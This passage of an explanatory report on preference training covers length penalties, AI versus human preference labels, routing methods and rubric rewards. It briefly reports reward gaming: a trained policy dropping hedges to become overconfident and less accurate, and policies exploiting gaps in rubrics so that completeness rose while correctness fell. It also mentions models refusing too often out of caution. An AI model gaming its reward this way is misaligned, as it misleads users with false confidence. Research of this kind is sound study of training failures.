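| Average response (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The strongest penalty shortened responses as intended and left MMLU scores unchanged, but it made the model more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without a penalty had neither effect on TriviaQA, so the penalty caused them. The penalty had no clear effect on how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

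Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts the pressure of training onto another feature. They attribute this to hedges taking up tokens and reward models tending to score confident answers higher. A model trained to be brief can therefore drop "I'm not certain, but" without losing reward.

That explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because leaving out a hedge doesn't make a right answer wrong. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points. The model may have learned to answer before recalling enough, or the strong penalty may have damaged it in some other way. MMLU might not detect such damage because it required only single-letter answers. The researchers didn't test whether the trained model's rewards had come to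 depend more on confidence.

The penalty was also correcting a small problem. Without it, responses grew by only 12 tokens, partly because training cut them off at 256 tokens. The milder penalty brought them back to about their original length, and the drop in TriviaQA accuracy to 52% at that setting could be chance. The harm was clear only when the penalty made responses shorter than before training, and its size is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

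The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. It shows that a length penalty can do this kind of harm, but not how often penalties do so or whether larger models would react the same way. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test of the same kind of penalty on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, where the remaining fault was that the models refused too often out of caution. That study gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

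Other penalties may work better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales the rewards within each group of responses instead of subtracting a fixed charge per token. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average response of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while the rescaled version kept it at 1,178 and raised the score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 92.8. The length problem here was much larger than in the Llama experiment. But Arena-Hard doesn't measure whether a model is overconfident, so rescaling could still have the same side effect.

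### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Developers usually check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, use these scores to tell whether a correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere, or removed something useful. This holds even if they know the true quality of every response in the set.

The reason is that a correction's effect depends on what goes along with length in the model being trained. If the correction subtracts $g$ points per unit of length, then in the simple case they analyse the average of any other feature $f$ changes by

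$$\Delta f = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(f, \text{len})$$

which is the earlier covariance formula applied to the subtracted term. The table gives a version of their example with $g$ and $\beta$ at 1, every feature measured in standard deviations, and correlations of 0.5 or −0.5. The reward model, the correction and the test set are identical in all four rows, and only the model being trained differs.

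| In the starting model, longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Worse, and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| Better, and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | The bias moves and quality falls |
| Better, and equally confident | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The developer can't determine which row applies from a test set of other models' responses. The proof shows only that fixed tests can fail, not that they are worthless. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, reward models with higher scores on RewardBench generally produced better policies, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. Their definition of substitution also includes any change in an irrelevant feature, so a correction that lowered quality and happened to reduce overconfidence would qualify.

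To find out which row applies, the developer has to compare the policy's own responses with and without the correction, measuring their quality and the features the correction wasn't meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training and found none that supplied all of this evidence. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the researchers' own re-tests. Another 12 showed better results from the trained policy but didn't adequately measure side effects, and the remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. These last 25 works don't show that their corrections fail, so most of the corrections may still work.

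A developer can check a correction for side effects without a full training run by having the reward model pick the best of many responses before and after the correction, then comparing the picks for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this with at least two unrelated starting models. This check can rule out side effects only on features that the developer thought to measure, and the developer still needs an independent way to judge quality, which is hardest to find for subjective questions.

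## Replacing or supplementing human labels with AI labels

An AI label is a preference label from a language model instead of a person, and developers train on it in the same way as a human label. A language model can produce new labels at any time, often for a few cents each, whereas corrections can only rework the labels a developer already has.

### How a language model labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the Google study behind the $0.67 estimate for a human label, describes the procedure in detail. The researchers gave Google's PaLM 2 model some instructions, a Reddit post and two numbered summaries. The model first wrote a short explanation of which summary was better. The researchers added this explanation to the prompt and recorded how likely the model was to write "1" or "2" next. They then repeated everything with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results:

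$$p_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{“1”} \mid A \text{ first}) + P(\text{“2”} \mid B \text{ first})\Big]$$

Suppose a model judging the moon answers favours A with 90% probability when A comes first but only 40% when A comes second. Averaging the two gives a label of 65% for A. The reward model can train on that percentage, so an AI label can record how close the choice was.

Averaging matters most for small models. The table shows how often three sizes of PaLM 2 matched the human label and how often they picked the same position after the summaries were swapped.

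| Model | Matched the human label | Picked the same position both times |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| Extra small | 62.7% | 56% |

The models agreed with human annotators on 78% of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset. This comparison probably favors the models, because the researchers tested them only on pairs where the human annotator had been very confident, and people probably agree more often on those pairs too.

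### Google's comparison with human labels

Lee and colleagues then trained one small policy on AI labels and another on human labels, and had people judge the results.

| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses judged harmless | 88% | 76% |
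| Reward model's accuracy on human labels for summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels as often as those from the policy trained on human labels. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace ordinary annotators' labels for short summaries. But the reward model trained on AI labels was clearly worse at predicting people's choices, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of label contain the same information. Both policies also wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and length seems to account for about half of their advantage over it.

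Adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help. A policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study also tested training without a reward model. The language model instead rated each new response from 1 to 10 during training, so there were no labels to become outdated. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model and the same small labeller.

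### Price and speed in late 2026

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated the price of an AI label at $0.06, using GPT-4's prices in 2023. Each label took two passes, with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens per pass. Current prices are lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount for batch jobs. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. The table applies these prices to the paper's token counts and to a longer chatbot comparison, assuming a plausible 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per pass.

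| Labeller | Two short summaries | Two long chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023 | $0.057 | $0.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.023 | $0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra in batches | $0.011 | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.005 | $0.03 |

A five-minute human label at $20 an hour costs $1.67 in wages, about ten times GPT-6 Astra's price for the long answers. If the model reasons at length, using 10,000 output tokens per pass instead of 1,000, its price rises to $1.06.

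The saving in time is even larger. Jha ran three open models on a single workstation, and each judged 2,500 pairs in both orders in 49 to 122 minutes. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take one and a half to three and a half days, compared with more than four weeks for the 200 people in the earlier example. A developer can therefore label fresh responses every time it updates its model.

### Which faults AI labels copy

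Cheap AI labels don't help if they repeat human annotators' mistakes, and in some respects AI judges do worse than people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges favor long, vague answers even more than people do. The three AI judges Jha tested agreed with crowdworkers more than with experts, and they reversed 24–45% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

Averaging an AI labeler's verdicts over both orders of a pair of responses removes its preference for a position. But if the verdict reverses when the order is swapped, the average is close to a tie, so the developer has run the labeler twice but learned little about that pair.

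Biases about content are harder to remove. Asking one model for 100,000 labels is a bit like asking one person for all of them. *ABC-Align* (2026), a paper on correcting AI labels, points out that the model's errors are therefore systematic rather than random.

### Models standing in for demographic groups

If an annotator pool contains too few people from some group, a developer might ask a model to answer as a member of that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models. The models rated how intimate, offensive or polite a text was on a five-point scale, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. The researchers compared their answers with 43,402 ratings by 971 people, using the score

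$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average number of steps on the scale that ratings would have to move for the two distributions to match. If half the ratings had to move one step, $s$ would be 0.875.

When given no profile, the models generally matched the labels of White and college-educated annotators most closely. For the instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use as judges, the average gap in $s$ between White and Black annotators was 0.047. The models matched men's and women's labels equally well.

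Adding a demographic profile often reduced the models' match with annotators. When instruction-tuned models judged offensiveness as a Black person, their match with Black annotators fell by 0.074, and when they judged as a Black woman, it fell by 0.087. The next table, with ratings rescaled to 0–1, shows why.

| Profile | Group's actual difference from the average rating | Shift in the models' ratings |
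|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly like everyone else, but the models' ratings implied that women were more easily offended. For Black annotators, the models' ratings shifted in the right direction but too far. Overshooting can't fully explain why the ratings moved further from people's, since the models' shift of 0.080 is closer to the annotators' 0.052 than no shift would be. The models had probably rated the comments as too offensive to begin with, so any upward shift increased the gap.

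Preference labels might suffer less from this fault, because a profile that raises the offensiveness ratings of both responses equally doesn't change which one is preferred. The human data in the comparison are also limited, with about six ratings per text across all groups. Even so, the results are a strong reason to recruit the missing people instead of simulating them.

### Sending each pair to a person or a model

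Routing sends a pair to a person only where human judgment is likely to help most. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes an early version from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers built MultiPref, a dataset with both human and GPT-4 labels. They then made many datasets that mixed the two kinds of labels, trained a reward model on each, and recorded each model's score on RewardBench.

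They then fitted a quadratic regression that predicts the score from counts describing the pairs sent to people, such as how many had a long prompt or two very similar responses. With the regression, they could compare thousands of possible mixes of human and AI labels without training a reward model for each, and pick the one with the highest predicted score.

On MultiPref, a mix of AI labels and about 37% human labels beat human labels alone. At $1.67 for a human label and $0.16 for an AI one, that mix would cost about $0.72 per pair, 57% less than using only human labels. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need human labels and that the hardest ones may be too difficult for people as well.

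The result is weaker because RewardBench has fixed right answers, and GPT-4's labels may have matched those answers better than crowdworkers' labels did. That would be an improvement on questions of fact, but not necessarily on questions of taste. The regression also has to be trained on pairs labeled by both GPT-4 and crowdworkers, so the savings only begin with the next dataset.

A more recent method also considers whose preferences the AI labels get wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, have one model predict each person's choice and use several other models to estimate how wrong that prediction is:

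$$e = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

Here $p$ is the first model's probability that the person prefers response A, and $\mu$ is the average of the other models' probabilities. If both are 50%, the expected error $e$ is 0.25. If both are 90%, $e$ is 0.09. If $p$ is 90% and $\mu$ is 30%, $e$ is 0.57, so the method would send this pair to a person before a pair for which every model's probability is near 50%.

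The method gives extra weight to people whose labels are currently least accurate. In the main experiment, reducing error by the same amount counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.7 as for someone with a score of 0.9. Developers can also give more weight to a group they choose.

With human labels for 20% of the pairs, a policy recovered 75–86% of the gap in prediction quality between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. However, the "human" labels in that experiment were the recorded choices of synthetic characters, who are presumably more consistent than real annotators. The method also relies on models disagreeing with one another. If they all share a stereotype about some group, as Occhipinti and colleagues' results suggest they might, the mistaken labels will look safe and no person will check them.

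*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends easy items to a cheap model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the most uncertain to a human expert. It sets the two cutoffs to guarantee, with high probability, that the overall error rate stays below a limit the developer chooses. On common benchmarks this cut labelling costs by 78.51%. Measuring an error rate requires a correct label, so the guarantee is of little use for pairs on which people's tastes differ.

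### Using a few human labels to correct many AI labels

Another approach has people label a small sample of pairs that a model has also labelled, and uses the differences to correct the rest. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt Direct Preference Optimization in this way:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\text{AI}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI}) - \ell_i(\text{human})\big]$$

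The first term is the policy's average loss on $N$ pairs with only AI labels. The second uses $n$ pairs with both human and AI labels to estimate how much the AI labels distort that loss. The weights $w_i$ account for the two sets of responses coming from different models. Xia and colleagues warn that mixing in some human labels doesn't generally remove the bias. This fits Google's result, where mixing human and AI labels brought no gain.

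A small set of human labels can correct an average computed from AI labels. Suppose a model picks the flattering response in 80% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, labeled by both the model and people, the model picks the flattering response 30 percentage points more often than people do. Subtracting that difference gives an estimate that people would pick the flattering response 50% of the time.

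The correction removes the bias but may not save much human work. If the model never rejects a flattering response that a person chose, the corrected estimate from 400 human labels and 10,000 AI labels is about as precise as one from 460 human labels alone. If the model instead disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs, always in favour of flattery, it would be about as precise as one from 1,740 human labels.

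*ABC-Align* cites a proof of a similar limit for evaluating models. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This is discouraging for developers of the strongest models, who often can't find a more accurate one to use as a judge.

### Skywork's 26 million pairs

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest published example of people and models working together. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. They first ran eight rounds of labelling on about a million pairs. In each round, people carefully checked a small set, and language models labelled a larger one after seeing similar human-checked examples. They trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones.

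The next round focused on the reward model's weak points. If the reward model gave the human-preferred response a probability $p$ of 50% or less, the researchers retrieved eight similar pairs for the language models to label. If $p$ was above 50%, they retrieved $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up, which meant four at 60% and one at 95%.

The final stage sorted the remaining pairs without human involvement. To pass, a pair's original label had to match the prediction of a separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. It also had to match the prediction of either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier rounds.

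An experiment on the first round suggests that the human work mattered most. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points. The annotators could consult AI assistants, so the 2.3-point gain can't be credited to human judgment alone.

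The researchers also reversed the labels of the 14 million rejected pairs and added them back. The average score of their best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. In Yeh and Li's experiments, reversing suspect labels worked less well than removing them. The results may differ because Skywork selected pairs more carefully, or because Skywork scored reward models on benchmarks while Yeh and Li scored trained policies.

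### Automatic checks and scoring rubrics

For some requests, a developer doesn't need anyone's overall preference because a program can check the response. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run tests on code, or check some instructions about form. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A confident tone doesn't affect the result of such a check. But as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, the method depends on having a verifiable answer.

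Where no program can check the answer, an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns the list into a reward. In its simplest form, this is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. An automatic check is a rubric with a single criterion. A rubric for the moon question might give 5 points for explaining that the effect is an illusion, 3 for making no false claim about the atmosphere and 2 for being easy to follow. The correct answer would score 1, and the confident wrong answer would score at most 0.2, however polished it is.

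A rubric also stays useful longer than a preference label, which covers only one pair of responses. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends 30 minutes writing a rubric for a prompt, the developer can use that $50 of work to grade every response the model writes to that prompt.

Rubrics can also improve on automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study in which combining checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Another study it describes used rubrics to penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that would have passed a check of the final answer.

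The weakness of rubrics is that a language model usually decides whether a response meets each criterion. Narrow questions leave less room for style to influence its verdict, but it can still miss a false claim. A model trained on a rubric may also learn to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out, as may have happened in the run that Lamparth and colleagues cite, where completeness rose and correctness fell. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts. An expert can do that for a medical answer, but a rubric for a wedding toast would mostly reflect the expert's taste.

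### How much human preference data developers still use

Leading companies don't disclose the balance of human and AI labels they use. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent collections of human labels released for training models.

The evidence suggests that human preference labels now have a smaller and more specialised role. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip them and use AI labels or ready-made reward models. Much of the other paid human work now consists of writing prompts and difficult tasks, and AI feedback has expanded from choosing the better response to applying rubrics. The best public count of human comparisons from a large developer is Meta's 1.4 million for Llama 2, which dates from 2023.
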